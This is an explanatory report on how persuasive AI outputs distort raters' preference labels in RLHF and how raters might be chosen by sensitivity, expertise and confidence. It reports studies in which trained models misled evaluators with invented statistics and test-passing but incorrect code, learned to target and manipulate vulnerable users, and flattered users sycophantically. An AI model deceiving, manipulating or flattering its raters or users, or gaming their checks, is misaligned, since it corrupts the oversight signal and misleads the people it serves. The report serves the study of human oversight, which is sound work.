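# Individual differences in susceptibility to AI persuasion and the selection of raters

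## How persuasion gets into preference labels

Companies train large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly on human judgements. People called raters or annotators read a model's outputs and record which of two is better, or whether a single output is good enough. Each recorded judgement is a preference label. These labels steer training, so if many raters err in the same direction, the model can learn to produce the kind of output they wrongly favoured.

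Persuasion is one source of such mistakes. Language models write fluent, confident arguments that can lead raters to approve wrong answers. People also differ in susceptibility, meaning how far an AI's argument moves their judgement, whether or not the argument is right. Anyone who hires raters might therefore want to know whom to pick, how to test them and how much this selection would help. The answers depend on how one person's judgement affects the finished model.

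### From a judgement to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters first see a prompt with two responses side by side. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that store information about their users, chose on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better"; in other projects, raters only choose the better response. The developer then uses these labels to train a reward model, which gives a response to a prompt a numerical score estimating how much raters would like it. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its outputs score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

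The Bradley–Terry formula is the usual way to relate scores to choices. If two responses have scores r(A) and r(B), the chance that a rater prefers B is 1 / (1 + exp(r(A) − r(B))). This chance is one half when the scores are equal and approaches one as r(B) rises further above r(A).

Suppose a user asks whether 221 is prime. Response A is just "No." Response B is "Yes", followed by reasons: 221 is odd, its digits add up to 5 so 3 does not divide it, it does not end in 5, and 7 and 11 leave remainders. These reasons are all true, but 221 is 13 × 17, so A is correct. If 70 raters in 100 prefer B, the reward model will score B higher than A by ln(70/30), or about 0.85.

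The last step widens that gap. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works with the idealised result of training, which scales each response's original probability in proportion to exp(βr), where r is the response's score and β is the optimisation pressure. A model that at first gives A and B equally often ends up giving B 70% of the time with β = 1 and 93% of the time with β = 3. A developer can get much the same effect without retraining by using best-of-N, which draws several responses and returns the one with the highest score. With four draws from the original model, B comes out 94% of the time. A 70–30 split among raters has then produced a model that is nearly always wrong on this question, although nobody intended to mislead anyone. The result also depends on the starting point. A model that at first gave B 1% of the time would reach only about 11%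 at β = 3.

Some developers get their preference labels from other language models. According to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), the open datasets UltraFeedback and Tülu 3 use AI judges, while HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 use human raters. The choice of raters matters only for human labels, but AI judges can also be swayed. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) put explicit social pressure on AI judges to change a preference they had just stated, and the median judge did so 91% of the time.

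### Three ways an argument reaches the rater

The response being judged often contains its own argument, as B did. Its presentation can also influence the judgement. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* collects findings that raters and reward models favour longer responses, lists, bold text, emojis, and responses that match the user's views. The last of these preferences is called sycophancy, and Shapira and colleagues measured it in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions in which the user had signalled a false belief, generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and compared the scores. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Stronger best-of-N selection made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, so optimisation amplifies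 whichever preference the labels already contain.

An argument can also reach raters as an explanation attached to an answer. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, argue for and against the correct answer and one wrong answer to each of 100 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. They then collected 3,000 plausibility ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Supporting arguments raised the ratings of wrong answers by a little under half a point, but lowered those of correct answers by 0.26 points on one set of questions and 0.44 on the other, perhaps because a laboured defence of something obvious makes people doubt it. The gap between correct and wrong answers, which a preference label has to capture, fell from about 1.8 points to 1.0 on the first set and from 1.9 to 1.1 on the second. Arguments against the correct answers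 lowered their ratings by more than a point. The baseline ratings came from an earlier study with other participants, and plausibility is less clear-cut than truth, but ordinary raters ought to be hard to sway on common-sense questions.

In the remaining case, the rater talks with the model before judging it. On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, users write their own prompts and then vote on the replies, and commercial chatbots collect thumbs-up ratings during conversations. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that labels lean furthest towards agreement when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, since that person may share the misconception in the prompt. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2%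 of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A panel of mostly resistant raters is therefore poor protection if the model can tell which raters are susceptible. Deployed chatbots have had related problems. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, after which the model answered a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet with "That's incredibly powerful."

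### What a label is worth

Information theory can measure how much information labels lose when persuasion makes raters less accurate. Suppose one of two answers is correct, each was equally likely to be correct beforehand, and a rater picks the correct one with probability p. The label then carries 1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) is the binary entropy, the uncertainty that remains after the label is known. A label carries one bit if the rater is always right, about 0.28 bits at 80% accuracy, about 0.03 at 60%, and none at 50%. A developer would therefore need nine or ten labels at 60% accuracy to match one at 80%.

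The formula's value rises again below 50%, so a rater who is right 40% of the time also supplies 0.03 bits. This is mathematically correct, since anyone who knew that the rater was wrong more often than right could reverse the labels. But developers do not usually know this, and standard reward-model training uses every label as given. Labels from raters who are right less than half the time therefore train the model to prefer wrong answers, and buying more of them strengthens that preference.

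The formula gives the information in a single label. Ten labels provide ten times as much only if raters make their mistakes independently, and persuasion tends to correlate those mistakes because one convincing wrong answer can mislead many people. The usual quality check, showing raters the same item twice, can also miss persuasion. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same side 68% of the time. A rater with 80% accuracy who made independent errors each time would produce the same figure (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), but a rater whom the same argument fooled both times would look perfectly consistent. Written justifications are not much of a safeguard either. Wu asked 50 raters to explain their choices and sometimes showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. The raters failed to notice 91% of the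 swaps.

Wu also measured how wrong labels affect training by reversing a share of the labels in a standard dataset and training reward models on the result. Reversing 16% of labels halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses in a small reward model, while a larger model required 33% for the same effect. With half the labels reversed, best-of-N selection did no better than picking at random. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gap nearly eliminated the signal, while reversing the 30% with the clearest winner left it largely intact. Persuasion presumably changes labels mostly on close calls, where a rater has little else to go on, so modeling it as random noise probably understates the harm. Accuracy on the standard test fell by less than one percentage point when 10% of labels were wrong, so it gave little warning of the errors.

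### Wen et al. and the dispute over their experiment

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to observe this whole process with real people, though it is now two years old and used models far weaker than today's. Evaluators judged a model's outputs from before and after RLHF on tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide whether the answer was correct, with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct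 verdicts.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model built from evaluations of the same kind of task and once with one built from Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests, as a proxy for the quick checks that evaluators had run in a pilot. Approval of the outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across the three set-ups, while correctness barely changed.

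| Set-up | Evaluators' errors, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs they accepted, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

By the formula, the information in a programming label fell from about 0.10 bits to 0.005, though this conversion is rough because the evaluators did not err equally in both directions. In the reading task with the task-specific reward, accuracy dropped to 41.5%, so the labels were wrong more often than right. In programming, the evaluators spent slightly longer on the later outputs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not reduced their effort. The trained reading model invented statistics and kept its arguments consistent where the original had contradicted itself. The trained programming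 model wrote tangled code that failed the full test suite but passed the evaluators' own tests.

Wen and colleagues presented these results as the unintended product of an ordinary training pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and disagree in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The software had cut the stories so short during training that, by their estimate, 86–88% of the reading examples did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward model had not seen the stories at all. Under those conditions a model cannot learn to answer correctly, and about the only thing it can improve is how convincing it sounds. Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model that could take in more text, and let it reason before answering. Training against the general reward model then raised accuracy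 from 49% to 72%. The original team defends both choices in a reply printed with the LessWrong version of the critique, saying that shortened inputs are common in popular training software and that withholding the story imitated human raters who have no time to check long documents.

The critique seriously weakens the claim that normal RLHF produces misleading models by default, but it weakens the human measurements much less. Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with people, and the evaluators in the original experiment did have the passage. Careful, paid evaluators still accept more wrong answers when training rewards plausible argument over correctness, and this narrower finding is the one that matters to someone hiring raters. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say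 that this has already happened in deployed systems trained on users' feedback.

### How persuasive the models have become

Evidence published by the spring of 2025 suggested that language models persuaded about as well as people did. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations (g = 0.02), which is effectively zero. However, individual results varied widely, and the search for studies ended in May 2025. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, and over half of the estimates came from a single written message with no conversation.

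Newer models in live conversation are more persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations with a human persuader or an AI, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after talking. Relative to a neutral chat, ordinary members of the public shifted ratings by 4.7 points, winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for hours, by 8.3. AI shifted ratings by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

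The second experiment tested why the AI had beaten the debaters. Debaters who were coached on the AI still trailed it by 4.1 points, but its lead disappeared when it had to write at their length and speed. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without these limits and 12 with them. Across all the human and AI conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well. People also did not notice the inaccurate claims, as the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other party had lied. In the remaining experiments, AI beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points on attitudes and by nearly 15 pence on donations out of a £1 bonus.

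Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion by models instructed to persuade, and none of their participants was rating outputs. The mechanism should still worry anyone who runs a rating project, because a long answer full of specific claims also takes a rater longest to check. The effects faded from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 when the team contacted participants again five to ten months later, but a rater records the label within minutes, so the later fading does little to protect the label.

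These averages don't describe everyone. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, between 71% and 76% of evaluators made more errors after the model was trained with RLHF. Roughly a quarter did not, though with 35 people some of that is luck. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators who liked AI less were more accurate at correcting its suggestions. If people differ in susceptibility, a developer might be able to choose raters who resist persuasion. But raters who resist an AI's argument don't necessarily judge well, and the gain from choosing better raters could be small compared with the growth in model capabilities.

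## Telling resistance from good judgement

Raters hired because AI arguments rarely persuade them would approve fewer persuasive wrong answers, but they would also reject correct answers that surprised them. A rater who is sure that 221 is prime and never changes their mind will mark down a response that shows that 13 × 17 = 221. Resistance helps a developer only if it is selective, so a test has to measure how raters respond to good arguments as well as bad ones.

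### Two raters compared

Psychologists use signal detection theory to describe how well people tell a signal from background noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who check AI outputs. A rater's hit rate H is the share of true arguments (arguments for correct answers) that the rater accepts, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of false arguments the rater accepts.

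Suppose rater A accepts 70% of true arguments and 20% of false ones, while rater B accepts 30% and 10%. B is the more resistant, but whether B is also more accurate depends on how often the AI is right. If the AI is right a share q of the time, the rater's accuracy is

q × H + (1 − q) × (1 − F).

When the AI is right 80% of the time, A is right 72% of the time and B 42%. They are equally accurate when the AI is right 20% of the time, so B does better only when the AI is right less often than that.

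The theory assumes that each argument leaves the rater with an impression of how convincing it is. True arguments seem more convincing on average, but the impressions vary, and those from true and false arguments overlap. In the standard version they form two bell curves of equal width. The rater accepts any argument that seems convincing enough to pass a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations:

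d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve. For A this gives 0.52 + 0.84, or about 1.4, and for B −0.52 + 1.28, or about 0.8. A rater with a d′ of zero accepts true and false arguments equally often. The threshold has its own measure, c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)], which is positive for people who tend to reject arguments and negative for people who tend to accept them. It is 0.2 for A and 0.9 for B.

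B is therefore stricter than A but worse at telling true arguments from false ones. If A became strict enough to accept only 10% of false arguments, as B does, A would still accept 53% of true ones. For a developer worried about false approvals, hiring A and asking for more caution would be better than hiring B.

The threshold matters most when a rater approves or rejects a single output, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators did. In a side-by-side comparison, general scepticism makes both responses less convincing, so it has little effect on which one the rater prefers. If one response argues for the correct answer and the other for a wrong one, the theory predicts that a rater will prefer the correct one with probability Φ(d′/√2), which is 83% for A and 70% for B.

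### Strictness, accuracy and information

The best threshold depends on how often the signal is present and how harmful each kind of error is, as *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) explains for people who work with automated warnings. If the AI is right 80% of the time and both errors are equally harmful, a rater with A's sensitivity would do best by accepting 96% of true arguments and 63% of false ones, which would make the rater 84% accurate. That rater would look gullible in a test that used only false arguments.

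People can easily be too strict about accepting AI advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting fake videos. When the AI contradicted someone's own answer, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. These averages imply a d′ of about 0.4 and a strict threshold, with c at about 0.6.

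That strictness lowered accuracy because the AI was right in about three-fifths of the disagreements. Berger and colleagues also calculated that a second person who settled each disagreement without having seen the AI's answer would side with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong. Sensitivity would be almost the same, at about 0.5, but accuracy in the disagreements would rise from 52% to 62%, mostly because the second person would be less inclined to reject the AI's answer. Most of the advice in these datasets was only a label or a probability, so the figures don't measure how people respond to a persuasive argument.

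Accuracy is also a poor guide to a rater's value. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a rater who approves everything will be 80% accurate, which is more accurate than A. Those labels are worthless because they are the same for right and wrong answers. The information in a label is the entropy of the labels minus the average entropy that remains once we know whether the AI was right. When the AI is right 80% of the time, each of A's labels carries 0.12 bits, each of B's carries 0.03, and the labels of the rater who approves everything carry none. When the AI is right only 10% of the time, B is more accurate than A, by 84% to 79%, but A's labels still carry nearly four times as much information.

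An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how accuracy can rise without much improvement in judgement. Participants used different versions of an interface to receive AI advice that was right in 75% of trials. Between two of these versions, the share of correct advice they followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. By these figures, overall accuracy rose from 62% to 67%, while d′, which measures how well they told right advice from wrong, hardly changed, from 0.3 to 0.4. Accuracy rose mostly because people agreed more often with a system that was usually right.

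### Arguments from an AI with an assigned side

Bare advice involves no attempt to persuade. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that add one. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and stated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. The questions were hard, and students in a preliminary study got only 47% right.

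Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each. The advisor was usually an AI, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. It was told to argue for an assigned answer and was allowed to say false things. Participants knew only that the advisor might not always be correct. After each conversation they answered the question again, and Jones and colleagues recorded persuader success, the share of cases in which the participant's final answer was the one the advisor had argued for.

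The experiments varied whether the advisor was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and whether participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line hint instead of having a conversation, and in the fourth, some talked to a human persuader.

An advisor's record could affect how much people trusted it, so comparing all true arguments with all false ones would mix the effects of the argument's quality and the advisor's reputation. Jones and colleagues therefore pooled each person's first conversation, before the advisor had a record, with the final conversations from the three experiments that varied truth independently of the record. This left 677 cases in which an AI argued against the participant's initial answer. The table adds the final conversations of the fourth experiment, with d′ calculated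 from the group percentages.

| Conversations | Success, true answers | Success, false answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, first and final pooled | 81% | 71% | 0.3 |
| AI, first only | 82% | 60% | 0.7 |
| AI, final only | 81% | 78% | 0.1 |
| Experiment 4, final, AI | 78% | 63% | 0.4 |
| Experiment 4, final, human | 65% | 33% | 0.8 |

People mostly moved to the AI's side whether or not it was right. They accepted its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong. If the AI were right half the time, each judgement would give about a hundredth of a bit of information about whether it was right. Pooling people with different thresholds for accepting an answer tends to lower d′, the measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, so a typical individual may have done somewhat better. The gap between the two acceptance rates was larger in first conversations,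 partly because two of the experiments ended with the questions participants were least sure about, and confident people who are right are harder to talk out of their answers.

The human persuaders had more trouble defending false answers than GPT-5 did, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). If the pattern is real, sensitivity depends on the persuader as well as the rater, so a rater who does well against one model may do worse against a more skilful one.

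Some of the measured sensitivity may have come from GPT-4.5 rather than the participants. The model sometimes gave up its assigned position, and when it did, that position was almost always false. Only 12 of the 677 conversations ended this way, but without them the advantage of true arguments fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). Excluding them may go too far, since a participant's good objections could have made the model give up.

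Telling people the correct answers changed how much they trusted the AI advisor. In the first experiment, where people got this feedback, an AI that had always been right persuaded them in 95% of final conversations, and one that had always been wrong did so in 61%. In the second experiment, without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. Even with feedback, false arguments succeeded slightly more often than true ones in the final conversations (82% versus 76%), though chance could explain the difference. People had apparently become more or less willing to believe that advisor without getting better at judging its arguments.

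The participants in the first three experiments were psychology students at one American university, and nobody in any of the four experiments earned more for being right. Paid raters might try harder. Five conversations per person are far too few to estimate an individual's sensitivity, so the figures describe only groups.

### A quiz with money at stake

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) did pay quiz takers for correct answers. Of the 1,242 people they recruited online, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some took it alone, while others chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader, who earned money for winning them over. For each question, the software randomly told the persuader, human or AI, to argue for the correct or the incorrect answer, so quiz takers who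 chatted usually saw both kinds of argument. The questions mixed trivia, short-term forecasts and "illusion" items with an invented wrong option, such as a civilisation called the Shiamesh.

| Quiz takers | Followed truthful persuasion | Followed deceptive persuasion | Accuracy, truthful | Accuracy, deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With Claude | 88.6% | 45.7% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| With a human | 85.1% | 35.4% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
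| Alone | – | – | 70.2% | 70.2% |

Nobody knew the answers to the forecasting questions at the time, and the persuaders argued from recent trends, so the accuracy figures don't simply reflect how often people followed the persuaders.

Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders whether it was truthful or deceptive, and its lead was wider when it was deceptive. Compared with taking the quiz alone, its truthful arguments raised people's accuracy by 12 points and its deceptive ones lowered it by 15. At those rates, talking to Claude improves accuracy on average only if it is truthful more than about 55% of the time.

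Claude's arguments pulled people towards whichever answer it was defending and left their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones about the same. If accuracy under truthful persuasion is the hit rate and the error rate under deceptive persuasion is the false-alarm rate, then d′, which measures that ability, is 1.06 for quiz takers with Claude. It is also 1.06 for people who took the quiz alone, who chose the correct answer 70.2% of the time and the wrong one 29.8%. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3 and partly different questions, d′ was about 1.2 with the AI and 1.4 alone.

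The quiz figures are higher than Jones and colleagues' pooled figures mainly because the quiz covers everyone, including people who already favoured the correct answer. The pooled figures cover only people whose initial answer the AI opposed, which is a harder test and closer to what a developer wants to know about susceptibility.

One result suggests that people can become more selective. Over the ten questions, the share of quiz takers who followed Claude's deceptive arguments fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while the share who followed its truthful arguments hardly fell. A general rise in suspicion should have reduced both, although truthful arguments were so successful that a small change would be hard to detect. The quiz used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now two years old, and a newer model's deception might be harder to spot.

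Individuals also varied more in following deceptive arguments, with a standard deviation of 32 points, than in following truthful ones, with 16. Part of that spread is chance, because each person saw only about five arguments of each kind. Still, the figures are consistent with some raters rejecting more false arguments than their colleagues without rejecting many more true ones.

### What a selection test should measure

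A selection test should measure sensitivity. The threshold also matters, but a developer can adjust it later through instructions, feedback or pay, and the right threshold changes with the model's reliability. The test needs both true and false arguments, including some for correct answers that the rater is likely to find surprising, because a test made only of persuasive wrong answers would rank B above A.

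Research on AI advice already measures responses to the two kinds of argument separately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of this research, defines appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) measures it with two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch when they were wrong and the AI is right, and relative self-reliance is how often they keep their answer when they were right and the AI is wrong. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports these rates alongside a "switch fraction", the share of all disagreements in which people change to the AI's answer. B would look better than A on the switch fraction alone, because if the AI were right in half of the disagreements, B would switch in 20% of them and A in 45%.

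Combining the two rates into a single ratio can favour someone who rejects nearly every argument. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the rate of following correct advice by the rate of following wrong advice. On this measure A scores 3.5 and B scores 3, which is the right order, but someone who accepted 5% of true arguments and 1% of false ones would score 5 and rank above both, despite a d′ of only about 0.7.

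Sensitivity is hard to measure with a short test, because a rater who rejects every false argument has a false-alarm rate of zero and an infinite d′. The usual correction adds half a case to the number of arguments accepted and one to the total, for each kind of argument. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies it to people trying to spot AI teammates. With five arguments of each kind, a perfect score then gives a d′ of 2.8, and accepting a single false argument lowers it to 2.1. A developer would therefore need many more seeded items (rating tasks with known answers) to rank raters with any confidence.

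Much of the research on personal traits measures susceptibility and reveals little about sensitivity. Studies of political persuasion can hardly measure sensitivity, because a policy proposal has no correct answer to score people against. Even when correct answers exist, an analysis may average across arguments for true and false answers. Jones and colleagues found that each standard deviation increase in scores on a questionnaire about susceptibility to persuasion was associated with about four points more persuader success, mainly because people low in need for cognition (the enjoyment of effortful thinking) were easier to persuade. They controlled for whether the AI argued for a true or a false answer, so the four points are an average across both.

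Very different people could produce that average. The pooled acceptance rates of 81% for true arguments and 71% for false ones give a d′ of 0.32. A group that accepted four points fewer of both would have a d′ of 0.30, which is no better. A group that accepted eight points fewer false arguments and just as many true ones would have a d′ of 0.55. With equal numbers of true and false arguments, both groups would look equally resistant, but only the second would give a developer better labels.

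## Choosing raters by what they know

Expertise is an obvious thing to look for in a rater, because someone who knows a subject ought to reject more false arguments about it while accepting just as many true ones. Expertise can mean three things that don't always go together. Self-rated expertise is how much people say they know about a field, tested knowledge is how well they score on questions about it, and item knowledge is whether they know the answer to the question in front of them. A rater with a physics degree may still wrongly think that a bathtub full to the brim overflows when the ice floating in it melts. Item knowledge has the best evidence behind it, although even people who are confident in the right answer often let an AI talk them out of it.

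### Why the moderately informed might move most

The psychologist William McGuire argued in the 1960s that a message changes someone's mind only if the person takes it in and then accepts it. The political scientist John Zaller built a theory of public opinion on this idea in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Knowledge makes the first step more likely, because informed people follow more of the news and understand more of it. It makes the second step less likely, because they have more to set against the message. The chance that a message changes someone's mind is the product of the two:

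P(change) = P(reception) × P(acceptance, given reception).

The table applies this to three people, with invented numbers. The last column shows what happens if all three have a 90% chance of taking in the message.

| Knowledge | Reception | Acceptance, given reception | Change | Change with 90% reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 90% | 18% | 81% |
| Moderate | 60% | 60% | 36% | 54% |
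| High | 90% | 20% | 18% | 18% |

Moderately informed people are the easiest to persuade, because the least informed miss most of the message and the best informed reject it. If this held for rating work, a developer who replaced complete novices with people who knew a little would get raters who were easier to mislead.

Rating work is probably closer to the last column, though, because developers pay raters to read each response and chatbots usually explain themselves in plain language. Novices therefore take in more than they would from a newspaper, and the least informed raters would then be the easiest to persuade. The hump could return for material that novices can't follow, such as a proof or a long program, but only if raters ignore arguments they don't understand. A rater who can't follow a proof may instead approve it because it looks professional, which the model doesn't account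 for.

A rater's resistance to a message is also weak evidence that the message is false. In Zaller's account, informed people resist messages that conflict with their political leanings because they know enough to notice the conflict. They might resist a correct message for the same reason. An expert could likewise reject a correct answer because it contradicts the usual view in the field.

### Self-rated expertise and confidence in an answer

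In the quiz experiments in which an AI argued for an assigned answer, Jones and colleagues asked participants to rate their own expertise in physics, logic and probability. People who rated themselves higher were more confident and got more questions right in those fields, but the difference was small. Near 50% accuracy, each additional unit of self-rated expertise was associated with an increase of a little under two percentage points in correct answers.

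Self-rated expertise did not predict resistance to the AI (p = 0.40 across the three fields). In one field, probability, people who claimed more expertise were somewhat easier to persuade (p = 0.036), but one such result in three tests could easily be due to chance.

This is weak evidence against hiring real experts. Only 3% of the ratings were "Advanced", and most of the participants were psychology students who may have differed very little in what they knew. The 123 participants in the first experiment scored between 30% and 67% on 30 two-choice questions, a range no wider than guessing would typically produce (about 27% to 73%). With so little real variation in knowledge, even a strong link between knowledge and resistance would have been hard to find.

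Real experts should also be harder to talk out of correct answers and easier to talk out of mistakes, and these two effects can cancel out in an overall persuasion rate. Even so, the result gives developers a reason not to rely on asking applicants how much they know.

Participants' confidence in a particular answer was more informative. For every 10 additional points of initial confidence, the odds that the AI would persuade them fell by about 18%. The drop came almost entirely from people who had started with the right answer. The table shows the persuasion rates that Jones and colleagues estimated with a statistical model. It also shows d′, which measures how well people tell true arguments from false ones and was calculated from those rates.

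| | At 50% confidence | At 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Started right, AI argued for the wrong answer | 82% | 60% |
| Started wrong, AI argued for the right answer | 83% | 77% |
| d′ | 0.04 | 0.5 |

At 50% confidence, people switched to the AI's answer about equally often whether it was right or wrong. At 90%, they rejected many more false arguments but only slightly more true ones. This is the selective resistance a developer wants, but Jones and colleagues had not planned the analysis in advance. The pattern became slightly stronger when they excluded the few conversations in which the AI had given up its position.

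A likely explanation is that people who are confident and right often know why they are right, and can check the AI's argument against what they know. Another result from the third experiment fits this. Among participants who received no feedback, the AI persuaded people in 81% of its early conversations when it argued for the truth and in 48% when it argued for a falsehood. When participants saw only a one-line hint, true answers were no more persuasive than false ones (25% against 32%). People had been similarly sure of their answers in both cases, but only the conversation gave them an argument to examine. Each advisor was either always right or always wrong in these early rounds, so its record in previous rounds might explain some of the difference.

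Confidence still offers little protection against persuasion. In the last round of the same experiment, the AI argued against the correct answer each participant had been most confident in. Confidence in these answers averaged 95%, but participants changed them in 42% of conversations.

High confidence is also a poor sign of knowledge. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people held with at least 90% confidence were wrong. This is partly because the questions were difficult, with accuracy in the preliminary study ranging from 88% on the easiest question to 19% on the hardest. Confident raters should do better on ordinary material, but wrong answers are most persuasive when they match common misconceptions, since many raters already believe them. On one question, the AI had more success arguing that the recurring decimal 0.999… does not equal 1 than arguing, correctly, that it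 does.

### Political knowledge and prior position

Political experiments have far larger samples, but they show more about the effect of people's starting positions than of their knowledge. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), AI models argued for positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in Britain. A conversation raised agreement with the AI's position by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, and by 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed. With the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the figures rose to 15.9 and 26.5. People who disagree have more room to move towards the AI's position, so their larger shift doesn't show that they are more gullible.

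The figure for people who disagreed is again more useful for a rating project, because an argument can turn a correct judgement into a wrong one only when the rater would otherwise have disagreed with the AI.

The same experiments recorded participants' education and political knowledge. The main article doesn't break down the persuasive effect by either, but it does report tests in which some versions of the AI received this information, along with each person's confidence in their attitude and other details, and tailored their arguments accordingly. Across all methods, tailoring added only 0.43 points to the effect, and no single method added more than one point. Knowledgeable people therefore don't seem to need very different arguments, but they could still be harder to persuade if every argument works less well on them.

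There is some indirect evidence that knowledgeable people may be harder for AI to persuade. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type in the first of its two studies on petitions. The combinations from which people said they had learned the most also changed their attitudes the most (a correlation of 0.87). If AI persuades mainly by telling people things they didn't know, those who already know the facts should move less. But this correlation is across conversations rather than people, so it can't establish that knowledgeable people resist.

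What people learned had no clear relation to whether they signed the petition (−0.15). The conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who did not already support the cause, and increased signing mostly among people who did. These results were exploratory and concerned petitions, but they raise the possibility that a rater who already leans towards a wrong answer may need only a little encouragement to approve it. Studies that only measure whether people change their minds would miss this.

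*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment on economic misconceptions in which the AI was less persuasive when participants were first told that it was biased against their party. There was no evidence that this warning's effect depended on how much participants said they knew about the topic. People who knew more might still have differed in how far the AI persuaded them without the warning.

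### Judges who hear only one side

Researchers who study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves use a set-up closer to rating, called consultancy. A well-informed adviser argues for one answer, and a less informed judge decides whether to believe it. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in 2023 as a baseline for testing debate, in which two advisers argue for opposite answers. Their judges answered questions about a story they had not read. The adviser had read it and argued for the correct answer half the time (*Confirmation bias*, 2025).

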